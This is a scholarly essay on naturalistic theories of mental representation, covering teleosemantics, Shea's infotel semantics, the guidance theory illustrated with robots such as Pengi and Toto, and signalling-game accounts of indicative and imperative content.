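Millikan accepted the conclusion about the kimu and defended it by distinguishing the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it. She argued that nobody can see that a plant is nutritious, so if content were limited to visible properties, a tortoise could never think "chow this way". That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to limit all content to visible properties, but the tortoise differs from the kimu. Eating the plant relieves its hunger, so it can learn which plants are worth walking to. A kimu that has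 avoided the snorf notices no effect that it could learn from.

Carolyn Price defended Millikan's verdict on different grounds. Price argued that we attribute contents to make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can reply that wanting to see red is reason enough, and that cognitive scientists attribute contents to explain how an animal's capacities work, not to make its behaviour look sensible. On Neander's theory, B means "red" because the mechanism responds to red. That seems the more natural answer here, unlike in the frog's case.

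### Shea's input condition

Nicholas Shea's objection to consumer-based accounts concerned what content is supposed to explain. A wiring diagram of the frog already explains how light on its retina leads its tongue to move, without mentioning content. In *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), Shea argues that content also explains how the system deals with its surroundings. In particular, biologists often explain why an animal's behaviour succeeded by saying that a true representation caused it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called truth in this role a "fuel for success".

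But if a state's content is just the condition under which the behaviour it causes succeeds, then "the frog succeeded because its representation was true" seems to mean only that the frog succeeded because the condition for its success obtained. Shea compared this to the joke in Molière's *Le malade imaginaire* that a drug makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Shea allowed that mentioning truth adds a little information, since it excludes luck or help from someone else, but thought the explanation too thin to justify what biologists do.

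In "Consumers Need Information" (2007), Shea therefore proposed to supplement Millikan's theory with a condition on the input side. Shea called the result *infotel semantics*. For simple systems, a state of type R has content C if:

- Rs stand between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of a range of such states;
- Rs carry correlational information that C obtains;
- an evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today mentions that Rs carried this information;
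- C is the condition, specific to Rs, under which the consumer's response to them led to evolutionary success.

Here, a state R carries correlational information about a condition C if C is more likely when R occurs, within some region and period and for a common natural reason. This definition does not mention success. Shea argued that if a state's content depends partly on correlation, calling the state true means more than that its success condition obtained.

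This condition barely changes the verdicts on the frog and the kimu. Small dark moving things near a pond are more likely than other things to be food, so "food here" meets the condition. B occurs mostly on hilltops at dawn, where there are few snorf, so "no snorf here" presumably meets it too. Shea's theory requires a state to correlate with what it represents, but it doesn't require the animal to be able to detect that thing more directly, so Pietroski's objection still applies.

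Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, doubts that such a weak kind of information can explain success. The low calls of fin whales raise the probability of many things, including that it is the breeding season, that the caller is male and that there is little sea ice nearby. A state can even carry information about whatever would make the behaviour fail. Male *Photinus* fireflies fly towards the flashes of their females, but females of a predatory species, *Photuris versicolor*, imitate those flashes and eat the males that come. The male's visual state therefore raises the probability of a mate and also of being eaten. A more serious problem is that correlation belongs to a type of state, so a false instance carries the same information as a true one. A frog snapping at a pellet has the same information as a frog snapping at a fly, so that information can't explain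 why only one of them gets a meal.

Artiga also denies that Millikan's theory was ever circular. Success semantics may be circular if it defines content by the successes it is meant to explain, but on a historical theory, the content of a frog's current state depends on what happened to its ancestors. Biologists similarly distinguish a trait that is *adaptive*, because it helps its owner now, from an *adaptation*, which past selection produced. An elephant's tusks are adaptations even though ivory hunters now make them a danger to the elephant. Calling a trait an adaptation doesn't imply that it helps its owner today, so when the trait does help, the fact that it is an adaptation can help explain why.

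Millikan replied to Shea in the same journal issue. She agreed that natural information matters, but thought it explains what simple representational systems draw on and isn't needed to explain why true representations lead to success. She also preferred her own notion of *locally recurrent natural information*, which requires a reason why a correlation will continue to hold in a certain domain. Shea (2008) illustrates it with a child who recognizes its mother by her face. Faces change slowly, so she will look much the same next year, and a child who stays mostly among the same people can rely on her face to recognize her.

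Millikan's division of labour seems right. We need the correlation between small dark shapes and food to understand why the frog's states are true as often as they are, but to understand why a *true* one leads to a meal, it is enough to know that there was food where the tongue landed. Truth can therefore explain success without Shea's condition, though that condition is a good answer to a question about reliability, which biologists also care about.

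### How much work the mapping does

Artiga also objects that infotel semantics can't deal with new signals. Suppose a bee performs a waggle dance that no bee has performed before, and there is no nectar in the place it indicates. That dance has never correlated with nectar there, so on Shea's conditions it has no content and can't be false. On Millikan's theory it is false, because the mapping rule for bee dances covers new dances too. If a dance ten degrees further from the vertical means nectar ten degrees further from the direction of the sun, a dance at 84 degrees has a meaning even if no bee has produced one before.

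Millikan describes this rule as an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one correspondence between two sets that preserves their structure. Critics object that isomorphisms are far too easy to find. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, agrees about the mathematics. If there are n dances and n locations, there are n! ways to pair them off, which makes 24 for just four of each. Asking for structure as well doesn't help as much as one might expect. Let I be any such pairing, however scrambled, and let f be an operation on the dances, such as moving to the next one clockwise. Then

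g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y)))

is an operation on the locations that matches f exactly. To apply g to a location, find the dance that I pairs with it, move to the next dance clockwise, and take the location paired with that one. An isomorphism therefore exists whenever the two sets are the same size, and requiring one excludes almost nothing.

Shea concludes that the critics' objection nevertheless misses its target, because the isomorphism was never what fixed the content. The consumers' history does that. Bees found nectar by flying according to one pairing and would have gone hungry on the other 23. The requirement has real force only if we specify natural relations on both sides in advance, such as the rotation of the dance and the rotation of the flight path. Such a regularity also gives a new dance its meaning. A defender of infotel semantics could borrow the idea and require the correlation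 to hold for the whole family of dances, and not for each dance separately, though the conditions of 2007 do not say this. (Shea has since developed a different theory, based on what Shea calls task functions.)

### An illustration: the fruit-picking robot

A hypothetical robot picks strawberries. Its makers trained a neural network to identify ripe fruit, using labelled photographs in which all the ripe fruit, and nothing else, was red. The network learned to use colour alone. When the camera shows something red, an internal state R becomes active, and the arm closes on whatever is there. The example assumes that the arm's function is to collect ripe fruit and the visual network's function is to respond to red.

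| What the arm grasps while R is active | Consumer-based content: "ripe fruit here" | Producer-based content: "something red here" |
|---|---|---|
| A ripe red strawberry | True | True |
| A red plastic plant label | False | True |
| A strawberry that has turned red before it is ripe | False | True |
| A green strawberry under a red lamp | False | False |

The two accounts differ on the plastic label and the early strawberry. On the consumer-based account, the robot mistakes them for ripe fruit, whereas on the producer-based account it correctly sees them as red and the error is in the link from red to grasping. Shea's condition allows the consumer-based interpretation as long as the robot stays in a field where red things are usually ripe.

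The training photographs nearly reproduce Fodor's imaginary pond, because everything red in them was ripe and everything ripe was red. A network that detected ripeness would therefore have scored as well as one that detected redness. The grower's wishes can decide between these two contents, since the grower wants ripe fruit rather than red things, but a content that depended on those wishes would be derived.

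An engineer can fix the robot without deciding which account is right, by adding photographs of plastic labels and unripe red strawberries to the training data. Suppose the network then learns to use the fruit's shape and shine as well as its colour. On the producer-based account, R now means something new, because the network responds to different features. On the consumer-based account, R still means "ripe fruit here", and the robot now detects ripe fruit more reliably.

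## Robots and the guidance theory of representation, 1987–2015

Millikan and Neander could study a working animal, the frog, but engineers who wanted a machine to navigate had to decide what to put inside it. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers in artificial intelligence used a detailed internal model that listed the objects around the machine and their positions. A planning program searched the model for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and another program carried out the sequence. This method was slow, and in 1979 Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart took about five hours to cross a 20-metre room full of chairs because it stopped after every metre or so to take pictures and update its model. Outdoors, shadows moved during these stops and confused it.

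In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman recalls being one of several researchers who in 1985 independently came to think that sensible activity did not require plans. Chapman worked at MIT with Philip Agre, and in *What are plans for?* Agre and Chapman (1988) pointed out that planning is computationally intractable, that other agents disrupt any fixed sequence of steps, and that a simple program that executes plans needs instructions for every detail. Their other complaint bears on aboutness, because a plan that mentions block A requires something to work out which block on the table is A. Planners in simulated worlds could skip this problem because the simulation supplied the names.

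### Pengi

In the video game Pengo, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice cubes while bees try to sting it. The penguin and the bees can kick the cubes, and a sliding cube kills any creature it hits. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman 1987) presented a program that plays the game without an explicit model of it.

Pengi has states for roles, such as *the-bee-I-am-attacking* and *the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking*, whereas a conventional program would name every bee (BEE-34, BEE-35 and so on) and keep a record for each. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this *deictic* representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. The hyphenated names are only for human readers. The program itself uses a signal that is on or off depending, for instance, on whether the bee under attack is running away.

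The program's visual part can place a marker on an object, keep it there as the object moves, and trace a line from a marker in a given direction to the next thing. The rest is a fixed network of logic gates with no memory. At every moment, it computes a new joystick position and button setting from the results of the visual operations.

If no ice cube lines up with a bee, the penguin can kick one cube so that it slides against another and stops in line with the bee, then walk round and kick the same cube again. Pengi makes the second kick because its visual operations find a cube, a clear channel and a bee in a row, whereas a conventional program would make it as the last step of a plan. How the cube got there makes no difference, so Pengi has no plan to repair if the bee wanders off halfway through. Pengi won occasionally and was a slightly better player than Agre.

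When the penguin turns from one bee to another, the same signal now refers to the new bee, so the gates treat every bee the same way. But without a record of each object, an agent can fail to connect an object's different roles. Agre once used a coffee mug as a paperweight at an outdoor café, then lifted it to take a sip, and the newspaper blew away. A record of the mug as a single object would have listed both of its roles. Pengi can manage without such records partly because the whole board is always in view, so it never has to keep track of a bee behind a wall.

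What Pengi's states pick out depends on what the program is doing, so Agre's account is close to consumer-based theories. But Agre deliberately wrote about causal relationships instead of meaning, and his account therefore doesn't explain error. If a marker slipped from one bee to another during a chase, the description of the program doesn't determine whether the signal would be wrong about the old bee or right about the new one.

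### Brooks's robots and Toto

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots from control layers, each running from sensors to motors. In an early robot, the lowest layer moved it away from anything close, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A later robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, and its hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers. If a person put a can between the fingers, the robot carried it off as if it had found the can itself. No part of Herbert recorded that it was looking for a can or had got one.

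In "Intelligence Without Reason" and its companion paper, "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks (1991) argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. An internal model takes time to build and goes out of date, whereas sensors supply current information whenever a control layer needs it. Many readers took this as a rejection of all internal representation. Brooks replied that he objected to a central model with a symbol for every object, and to the explicit statement of goals. A single layer could still contain a partial model suited to its task.

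A robot seems to need some such model to set out for a place that its sensors can't detect. Around 1990 Maja Matarić, a student in Brooks's group, built a robot called Toto that could do this. Toto had a ring of sonar sensors and a compass, and it followed the edges of rooms and corridors. If the sonar detected something close on the right for a while and the compass heading stayed steady, Toto's software registered a wall on the right. It registered walls on the left, corridors and long irregular boundaries in similar ways.

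Each landmark had its own small process, or node, which stored the landmark's type and compass heading. When Toto detected a landmark, all the nodes compared it with what they had stored, and the one that matched became active. If none matched, an unused node stored the new landmark and linked to the node for the previous one. When a person selected a landmark as the destination, its node sent a signal that passed from neighbour to neighbour through the network, adding up the distance as it went. The active node then turned the robot towards the neighbour on the shortest route. The nodes that stored the landmarks also steered the robot, so no separate program consulted the map.

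In *Being There* (1997), Andy Clark called states like these *action-oriented representations*, meaning that they both describe some aspect of the world and prescribe a way of acting in it. A driver can use a street map for many purposes, but has to work out the turns from it. Toto's map produces turns directly, and is of little use for anything else, such as estimating the floor area. Clark's term describes how such states work, but doesn't explain what gives them their content.

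### The guidance theory

Gregg Rosenberg and Michael Anderson proposed that guiding action is what makes *any* state a representation. Rosenberg and Anderson (2004), in *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation*, gave a formal definition, and a longer paper, Rosenberg and Anderson's *Content and action*, circulated in the same year and appeared in 2008. In slightly simplified form:

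> A token T represents an entity E for a subject S in circumstances C if and only if S standardly uses T in C to guide actions with respect to E.

An "entity" here can be an object, a property, a state of affairs or a number. T guides action if the systems that control movement and reasoning use its features to choose between actions, or between ways of carrying one out. S uses T "standardly" if S has a lasting conscious preference or a conditioned reflex for using tokens of that type in this way. Rosenberg and Anderson's examples include a frog's inborn snap and a computer's printing routine. Strictly, neither is a conscious preference or a conditioned reflex, so "reflex" must cover any settled disposition.

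Most of the theory's weight rests on the phrase "with respect to". An action is with respect to E if at least one of these conditions holds:

- E is the action's *focus*, the thing that the agent is trying to change or control;
- the agent does this and not something else because of an assumption of information about E;
- the action is a piece of reasoning that could not guide movement without such an assumption.

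The focus is whatever the agent is ultimately monitoring as the action proceeds. An engineer who watches a gauge while adjusting an engine is monitoring the pressure, not the needle. Rosenberg and Anderson use "assumption of information" to mean a fact about how the system works, not another representation, which would start a regress. A computer about to print a document reads a string of characters from its disk and treats the string as identifying the printer. The computer contains no further statement that the string is about the printer. The string would represent the printer even if a random number generator had produced it, as long as it guided the computer correctly. A randomly generated string would not represent the printer under Shea's infotel semantics, because it carries no correlational information.

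### Error, fictions and numbers

On the guidance theory, a representation is in error for a given action if its guidance would make the action fail. Anderson and Chemero (2009), in *Affordances and Intentionality*, illustrate this with a string whose last four characters sometimes make the computer send the printer a command to staple the pages. If the printer has no stapler, the action fails because the string represents the printer as having a property it lacks. The string is still about that printer because the computer uses the string to deal with it.

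Error is thus relative to an action, and the same string is harmless when nothing needs stapling. Rosenberg and Anderson call a representation in error without qualification when most of the actions it guides in the circumstances would fail because of it. This is awkward because a belief can be false even though hardly any action based on it would fail. Someone who believes that the ice on a lake is 20 centimetres thick, when it is 18, could walk, skate and fish on it without mishap.

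The theory does better with things that cannot affect anyone. Suppose a child goes to bed early on Christmas Eve to encourage Santa Claus to bring presents. Santa Claus exerts no force on the child, but he is part of the child's reason for going to bed, so the child's state can be about him. Numbers exert no force either, but a person doing long division manipulates numerals by fixed rules and, by watching the numerals, monitors an operation on numbers.

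The difficulty is saying what makes something an agent's reason. Rosenberg and Anderson require an account of reasons that also applies to things without representations, such as a plant that turns towards the light to get more of it. They link the idea of a reason to Dennett's rules for interpreting behaviour, but take no position on what the rules should be. If the child's reason depends on how an observer interprets the early bedtime, the content also depends on the observer and is therefore derived.

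### What the past contributes

Millikan's theory also explains content by use, but by the past uses that explain why a representation's consumers exist. In *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, Anderson accepts that history usually produces a representation's content but denies that it is part of what the content consists in. Anderson thinks that representations are generally more like skills than like photographs. A photograph is of whoever stood in front of the camera, even if that person has an identical twin, whereas a competent pianist knows how to play the piano regardless of how the lessons went.

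The guidance theory implies that a robot assembled by a storm in a scrapyard could have representations on its first trip, if it could have reasons for acting. Anderson doesn't count the states of magnetic bacteria as representations, because the magnets simply pull the bacteria down, and the bacteria don't monitor oxygen or adjust their behaviour to it.

Anderson's main argument concerns two imaginary tribes whose members have an inner state that keeps them from eating poisonous tree frogs. Washing the frogs in salt water removes the poison. Members of one tribe wash the frogs and eat those that no longer feel slippery. Members of the other tribe take each frog to a cave, listen there, and usually let the frog go. Anderson suggests that the state means "tree frogs are poisonous" in the first tribe and "tree frogs are forbidden" in the second, although it spread in both because it prevented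 poisoning.

On Millikan's theory, the state presumably concerns poison in both tribes, since poison explains the benefit. This is the kimu problem again, and Anderson's answer seems more natural. But that answer depends on describing the second tribe as consulting an oracle about what is permitted. Their behaviour would be just as consistent with thinking sounds from the cave showed which frogs were safe.

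### Roberts's objections

Roberts (2009), in *Guidance, Selection, and Representation*, objected that the guidance theory can't explain some perceptual errors, leaves content too indeterminate, and attributes the wrong contents to some animals.

The example of perceptual error is the Titchener illusion, in which a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. When experimenters used poker chips as the discs, people misjudged their sizes but opened their fingers to the right width when picking one up, so the action succeeded despite the perceptual error. Anderson and Chemero reply that different states guided two different actions. The state that guided the choice of chip was wrong, and people who tried to choose the larger chip would fail. The state that guided the grasp was correct. On their view, a real counterexample would be a representation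 that is in error even though *every* action it supports would succeed. This answers the illusion well but sets a demanding standard, which the example of the person on the ice comes close to meeting.

The indeterminacy objection is the familiar question of whether a frog represents a fly or a black speck. Anderson and Chemero answer that the state is about whatever the frog is trying to catch, and that this connection isn't ambiguous just because we can describe the thing in several ways. They add that the guidance theory isn't a theory of descriptive content, which concedes a good deal. Philosophers who disagreed about the frog mostly agreed on which object it was snapping at, and wanted to know what the frog's state represented that object *as*.

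Roberts adapted the case of Pietroski's kimu to argue that the theory assigns the wrong contents. Suppose that rocks, trees and voles are all red in a kimu's habitat. The animal then seems to guide its movements with respect to each of them, though it can't tell a rock from a vole. Anderson and Chemero reply that careful observation would show the animal acting with respect to the red, not to whatever object is red. Their reply is convincing, and the guidance theory avoids the odd conclusion that the animal's state is about predators.

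Roberts proposed that representations serve to *select* actions, and that they depict *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that the surroundings offer for someone's goals and plans. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term. A staircase affords climbing to a person if each step is less than about 0.87 of their leg length, so the same stairs may afford climbing to an adult but not to a toddler. Anderson and Chemero agree that affordances matter but say that animals perceive them directly, and that representing them would be unnecessary. Chemero doubts that frogs represent flies at all. Anderson and Chemero also say that not everything that guides action is a representation, but they don't say what else a representation needs.

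### Why guidance may not be enough

*Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too* (Gładziejewski, 2015) argues that guiding action is not enough to make something a representation. Cars are for covering long distances, but not everything that covers long distances is a car. Similarly, guiding action may be the purpose of all representations without being what makes them representations. The paper uses William Ramsey's job description challenge against both the guidance theory and an older relative, Mark Bickhard's *interactivism*.

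Bickhard starts from systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame does this by vaporizing its wax, but only under one set of conditions. A bacterium can change what it does, and it keeps swimming when the sugar around it increases but tumbles when the sugar decreases. Each action succeeds in conditions where it helps the bacterium survive. In more complex organisms, internal states indicate which actions are currently possible. For Bickhard, the content of such a state is that the conditions for the action's success hold. If the action fails, the organism can detect that the state was false. Bickhard counts this as an advantage over historical theories, since no animal can inspect its ancestry. The advantage seems small, because on Millikan's theory too, a frog that misses its meal can learn from the failure.

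Gładziejewski objects that if having content just means leading to an action with success conditions, we could describe the action and its conditions without mentioning content. Bickhard's theory also counts too much as representation. In 2003 Randall Beer evolved a simulated agent that moved sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. No state in its small neural network varied with circles alone or diamonds alone, and Beer concluded that the agent had no representations. Yet activity in the network preceded each action and could lead to it, which seems to be all that Bickhard requires.

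Gładziejewski challenges the guidance theory through Anderson and Rosenberg's example of the frog, which they contrast with a slime mould whose movement is directly controlled by light. The frog's visual state is *decouplable*, because bits of paper can cause it as well as flies, and because surgery can change what it leads to. If a surgeon removes half of the frog's optic tectum, the nerve may grow into the other half, and the frog then snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski replies that an ordinary causal explanation is enough, since everything that triggers the state is small, dark and moving. Similarly, the fact that an electrician can rewire a light switch to work a different lamp does not make the switch a representation.

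To show what the guidance theory is missing, Gładziejewski imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, one follows a trail of red balls, and one uses a map. Each has a guide, but only the map-reader's success depends on the guide's structure matching that of the streets. On this *two-factor* proposal, a representation must guide action, and must do so through its structural similarity to what it represents. The similarity has to make a causal difference, so that distorting the map would make the walker more likely to get lost. This condition matters because, as Shea showed, some isomorphism exists between any two sets of the same size.

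### Toto and the charging robot

Toto's map satisfies both theories. Its nodes guide the robot with respect to landmarks, and the links between nodes match the routes between the landmarks. If someone swapped a few links, Toto would turn the wrong way at some corners, and the more links they swapped, the less often it would reach its destination. The map's role in steering is therefore no reason to deny that it is a map.

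The delivery robot's battery variable is a harder case. On the guidance theory, it represents the state of the battery, assuming the robot monitors the battery once it has docked. If a loose wire sets off the variable when the battery is full, the trip fails because the battery has no need of charge, so the variable is in error. A locked door also makes the trip fail, but not because of an error in the variable. If a steep ramp sets off the variable when the battery is half full, the robot docks and recharges successfully. The trip was unnecessary but didn't fail, so the variable is not in error on the guidance theory, though it is on Millikan's. This seems to be a defect in the guidance theory, since an engineer would want to fix mistakes that cause needless trips.

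On the two-factor proposal, the variable probably isn't a representation, because it only covaries with the voltage, being on when the voltage is low and off otherwise, and Gładziejewski holds that covariation alone is not enough. Suppose the robot also stores its charge as a percentage and compares it with what each delivery would use. With 30% left, it accepts a trip that needs 20% and refuses one that needs 40%. These choices work only if the order and spacing of the stored numbers match those of the actual charges, so the percentage seems to qualify as a representation. The robot could then set the on-off variable by checking whether the percentage is below 15. It would be odd if the percentage represented the robot's charge but the result of this check represented nothing, especially since the result sends the robot to the dock.

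## Saying what is so and saying what to do, 1969–2021

A shopper can use a list of groceries to decide what to buy, but the same list could also be a record of what is already in the bag. Elizabeth Anscombe discussed such lists in 1957, and *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) starts from them. If butter is on the list but not in the bag, the mistake is in the bag's contents when the list is for shopping, and in the list when it is an inventory. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. The list itself is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how people use it.

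The delivery robot's battery variable seems to have both directions of fit, since it tracks the battery's charge and also guides the robot's actions. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether such a state is a description, an instruction or both.

### Pushmi-pullyu representations

For Millikan, a representation is directive if it has the proper function of guiding its users to bring about what it represents, as a blueprint guides builders. It can have this function even if it rarely or never performs it. For example, most desires may go unfulfilled, and nobody will ever fulfil the desire to square the circle.

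The content of a descriptive representation is the condition that its users rely on, as with the beaver's splash. No particular effect makes a representation descriptive. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and both uses require an umbrella in the closet.

A hen's food call meets both definitions. When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks run to her and eat. If selection favoured the call only for this effect, its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. Running to the hen feeds them only if food is beside her, so the call also means that there is food here now. Millikan named such representations after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

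Millikan argues that the hen's food call is a single message that both describes and directs, rather than two messages joined by "and". An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure directive only by combining it with facts, so it must be capable of practical inference, such as reasoning from "there is food by the hen" and "let me eat" to "go to the hen". The chick doesn't need this ability because the call's location directly determines where it runs. If the call were a conjunction, a chick could detach "there is food here", remember it, and use it later for some other purpose. Millikan concludes that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which probably evolved from them.

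Millikan also thinks that people still have some representations that both describe and direct. Someone who intends to fly to Oslo on Friday will book the flight and turn down an invitation to dinner in London that evening. The intention directs the booking and informs other plans. Millikan suggests that a brain that already represents what it is going to do would waste space by storing a separate prediction. The directive and descriptive contents of an intention are the same, unlike those of the hen's call, because what the person is to do is also what the person will do.

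Some sentences may work similarly. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes a custom and tells a child to follow it. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", people start to leave and expect others to do the same. Millikan offers these human cases partly as speculation. They are less convincing than the hen example because adults can easily separate the two contents, as when they agree that a custom exists and then ignore it.

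### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) raised a similar question while explaining how signals could acquire meanings without prior agreement. In the simplest version of Lewis's game, a sender observes which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two messages. A receiver sees only the message and chooses one of two acts. Each state has one suitable act, and both players receive a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

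Each player has four possible strategies, which makes sixteen combinations. In two of these the receiver always does the right thing, and Lewis called them *signalling systems*. In two others the receiver always does the wrong thing, and in the remaining twelve the players succeed half the time on average. The two signalling systems are equally good, so neither message is inherently better suited to one state than the other.

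Players can arrive at a signalling system through simple learning. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes a model in which the sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has an urn for each message. Each of the sender's urns starts with one ball for each message, and each of the receiver's with one ball for each act. A player chooses by drawing a ball from the urn for the current state or message, then puts it back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, which makes the same choice more likely next time. Neither player has to understand the game or know what the other is doing.

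In a signalling system, each message goes with one state and one act. We could translate a message as "there is a leopard" or as "run up a tree", and nothing in the game makes either translation better. Lewis suggested classifying messages by who has to deliberate. If the receiver must work out what to do, the message is a *signal-that*, or indicative. If the sender works it out and the receiver simply acts, it is a *signal-to*, or imperative. If both descriptions fit, it is neutral.

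Simon Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) built this suggestion into the game. The players also choose whether to deliberate, and they succeed only if the act is right and the right player has deliberated. In one state, the sender should deliberate and the receiver should react at once; in the other, the roles are reversed. A successful pair therefore has one imperative message and one indicative message.

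Huttegger's best example is the California ground squirrel, which has one alarm call mainly for aerial predators and another mainly for predators on the ground. But squirrels sometimes give the "ground" call for a distant hawk, and the "aerial" call for a ground predator that is already close. These uses look like errors if the calls name kinds of predator. They make better sense if the "aerial" call means roughly "take cover" and the "ground" call means that a predator is about but there is still time to decide what to do.

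This is a helpful way to think about the squirrels, but it is hard to apply to simpler systems. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information and leads to an output as deliberation. On that definition, both the robot's comparator and its route planner deliberate, but neither does if we require something more like human reflection. Shea similarly objects to distinguishing automatic from non-automatic responses in the brain's simpler systems. Michael Franke objected on linguistic grounds that researchers who study a language don't identify its imperatives by finding out who deliberated. Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) instead based the distinction on the criteria linguists use to compare clause types across languages.

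### How much a signal leaves open

Kevin Zollman proposed in 2011 that indicatives and imperatives differ in the information they carry. An indicative should settle what state the world is in without settling what to do, and an imperative should do the reverse. Messages in Lewis's game settle both, so Zollman added a second receiver.

Suppose that a dispatcher controls two delivery robots, A and B, that meet in a narrow corridor. One of them has an urgent load, and each is equally likely to be the one. The urgent robot should go and the other should wait. The dispatcher has two messages, a short beep and a long beep, and can use them in two ways:

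- The dispatcher sends both robots a short beep if A's load is urgent and a long beep if B's is. On hearing a short beep, A goes and B waits.
- The dispatcher sends a short beep to whichever robot should go and a long beep to the other. Either robot goes on hearing a short beep.

Uncertainty is measured in bits. If the possibilities that remain after a signal have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty left is

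H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

This is 0 when one possibility remains and 1 when two equally likely possibilities remain. The figures below are for someone who overhears a short beep without knowing which robot received it.

| How the dispatcher uses a short beep | Uncertainty left about the state | Uncertainty left about the act | The signal leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it to both robots when A's load is urgent | 0 bits | 1 bit | Descriptive |
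| Sends it to whichever robot should go | 1 bit | 0 bits | Directive |
| Sends it to a single robot, as in Lewis's game | 0 bits | 0 bits | Neither way |

These results fit our intuitions, since the broadcast resembles "A's load is urgent" and the individual message resembles "go". But the results depend on ignoring which robot received the beep. If we know that A received it, A's load is urgent and A will go under either arrangement, which leaves no uncertainty about the state or the act. Zollman's test therefore applies to a message averaged over its receivers, and it doesn't distinguish the two arrangements from A's own position.

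The proposals also measure different things. As Chen explains it, Zollman's test is all or nothing. A signal is indicative only if it fixes the state completely and leaves the act at least partly open, and imperative only if it fixes the act completely and leaves the state at least partly open. A signal that leaves a little uncertainty about the state and a lot about the act is neither. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures content by how much a signal changes the probabilities of states and acts, and accepts that all signals have both kinds of content.

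Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein applied the same framework to signals inside an organism in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (2016). The word "predominantly" implies a difference of degree, which Zollman's test does not. Their idea is that some bodily signals have many different causes but few useful responses. Itches, for example, can have causes outside or inside the body that share little except that scratching helps.

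If the difference between descriptive and directive signals is one of degree, how we classify a signal can depend on whether we count the uncertainty it leaves or the uncertainty it removes. Suppose a monkey species faces eight equally common predators and has two equally common ways to escape. It has four alarm calls, each of which covers two predators and settles which escape to use. Each call leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the predator and none about the act, so it leans directive by the first measure. But it removes 2 of the original 3 bits about the predator and only 1 bit about the act, so it leans descriptive by the second.

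A more serious problem is that a bad sensor can make a signal count as an instruction under Zollman's test. If the robot's battery variable is always right, it leaves no uncertainty about whether the charge is low or whether the robot will set off for the dock, so the test favors neither a statement nor an instruction. If one in ten activations is a false alarm, the variable leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the charge and still none about the act, so it passes the test for an imperative. Repairing a loose wire would then change the kind of content the variable has. This is hard to accept, because the repair changes how often the variable is right but not how the robot relies on it.

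Chen added an explanation of how languages could come to *mark* the difference, as English does in "the door is closed" and "close the door". In this model, each message has two parts, and the receiver can see something that the sender can't. Sometimes the sender's information is enough to determine the best act, and sometimes the receiver has to combine it with their own observation. In about a third of the simulations where players learned to act perfectly, they developed a code in which one part of each message reported a state of affairs and the other showed whether the receiver could act on it immediately. This restores something like Lewis's criterion without requiring anyone to deliberate.

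### Whether every representation gives instructions

Millikan needs some representations to be purely descriptive or purely directive, since she thinks that many human beliefs and desires are. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), argues that her theory rules this out. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer.
2. The consumer has the function of producing some effect E, and an explanation of how it succeeded in the past must mention some condition S.
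3. The representation therefore has the descriptive content that S obtains.
4. The representation is supposed to make the consumer produce E, so it also has the directive content "do E".

The first two steps apply to anything the theory counts as a representation, so they imply that all representations are necessarily pushmi-pullyu. Artiga adds that this would remove a main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations. Philosophers hoped that purely directive states, such as desires, could have developed out of states with both kinds of content, but on this argument the two kinds could never have separated.

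The obvious reply is that a belief isn't tied to any particular action. Papineau, for example, held that a state loses its directive content once it stops serving specific kinds of behaviour. Artiga answers with imaginary beavers that respond to a tail splash in different ways. Some hide, while others run away, attack, guard the burrow or stop to think. The splash still means danger, because danger made all these responses useful. But to work this out, we had to identify the responses that mattered to selection. The splash is therefore supposed to produce one of them, and its directive content is "hide, or run, or attack, or guard the burrow, or think".

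This answer shows that the splash has the function of leading to some useful response, but that doesn't make it an instruction. An instruction to do any of the things that might be useful gives no guidance about which to do. Shea makes the related point that a beaver's hiding may explain why it survived, but its doing *something* on a long list doesn't. Shea thinks Millikan can say this too, because her theory takes content from the most immediate explanation of how the consumer succeeded.

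Millikan replied some years later that Artiga had misunderstood her position and left out features that block the argument. The mapping rule seems to be one such feature, since Artiga's summary of the theory doesn't mention it. A bee dance has directive content because changes in the dance correspond to changes in where the other bees fly. There is no such rule for the belief about the umbrella. If the person had believed the umbrella was in the car, what they did would still have depended on whether they wanted to stay dry or to find out about Susan.

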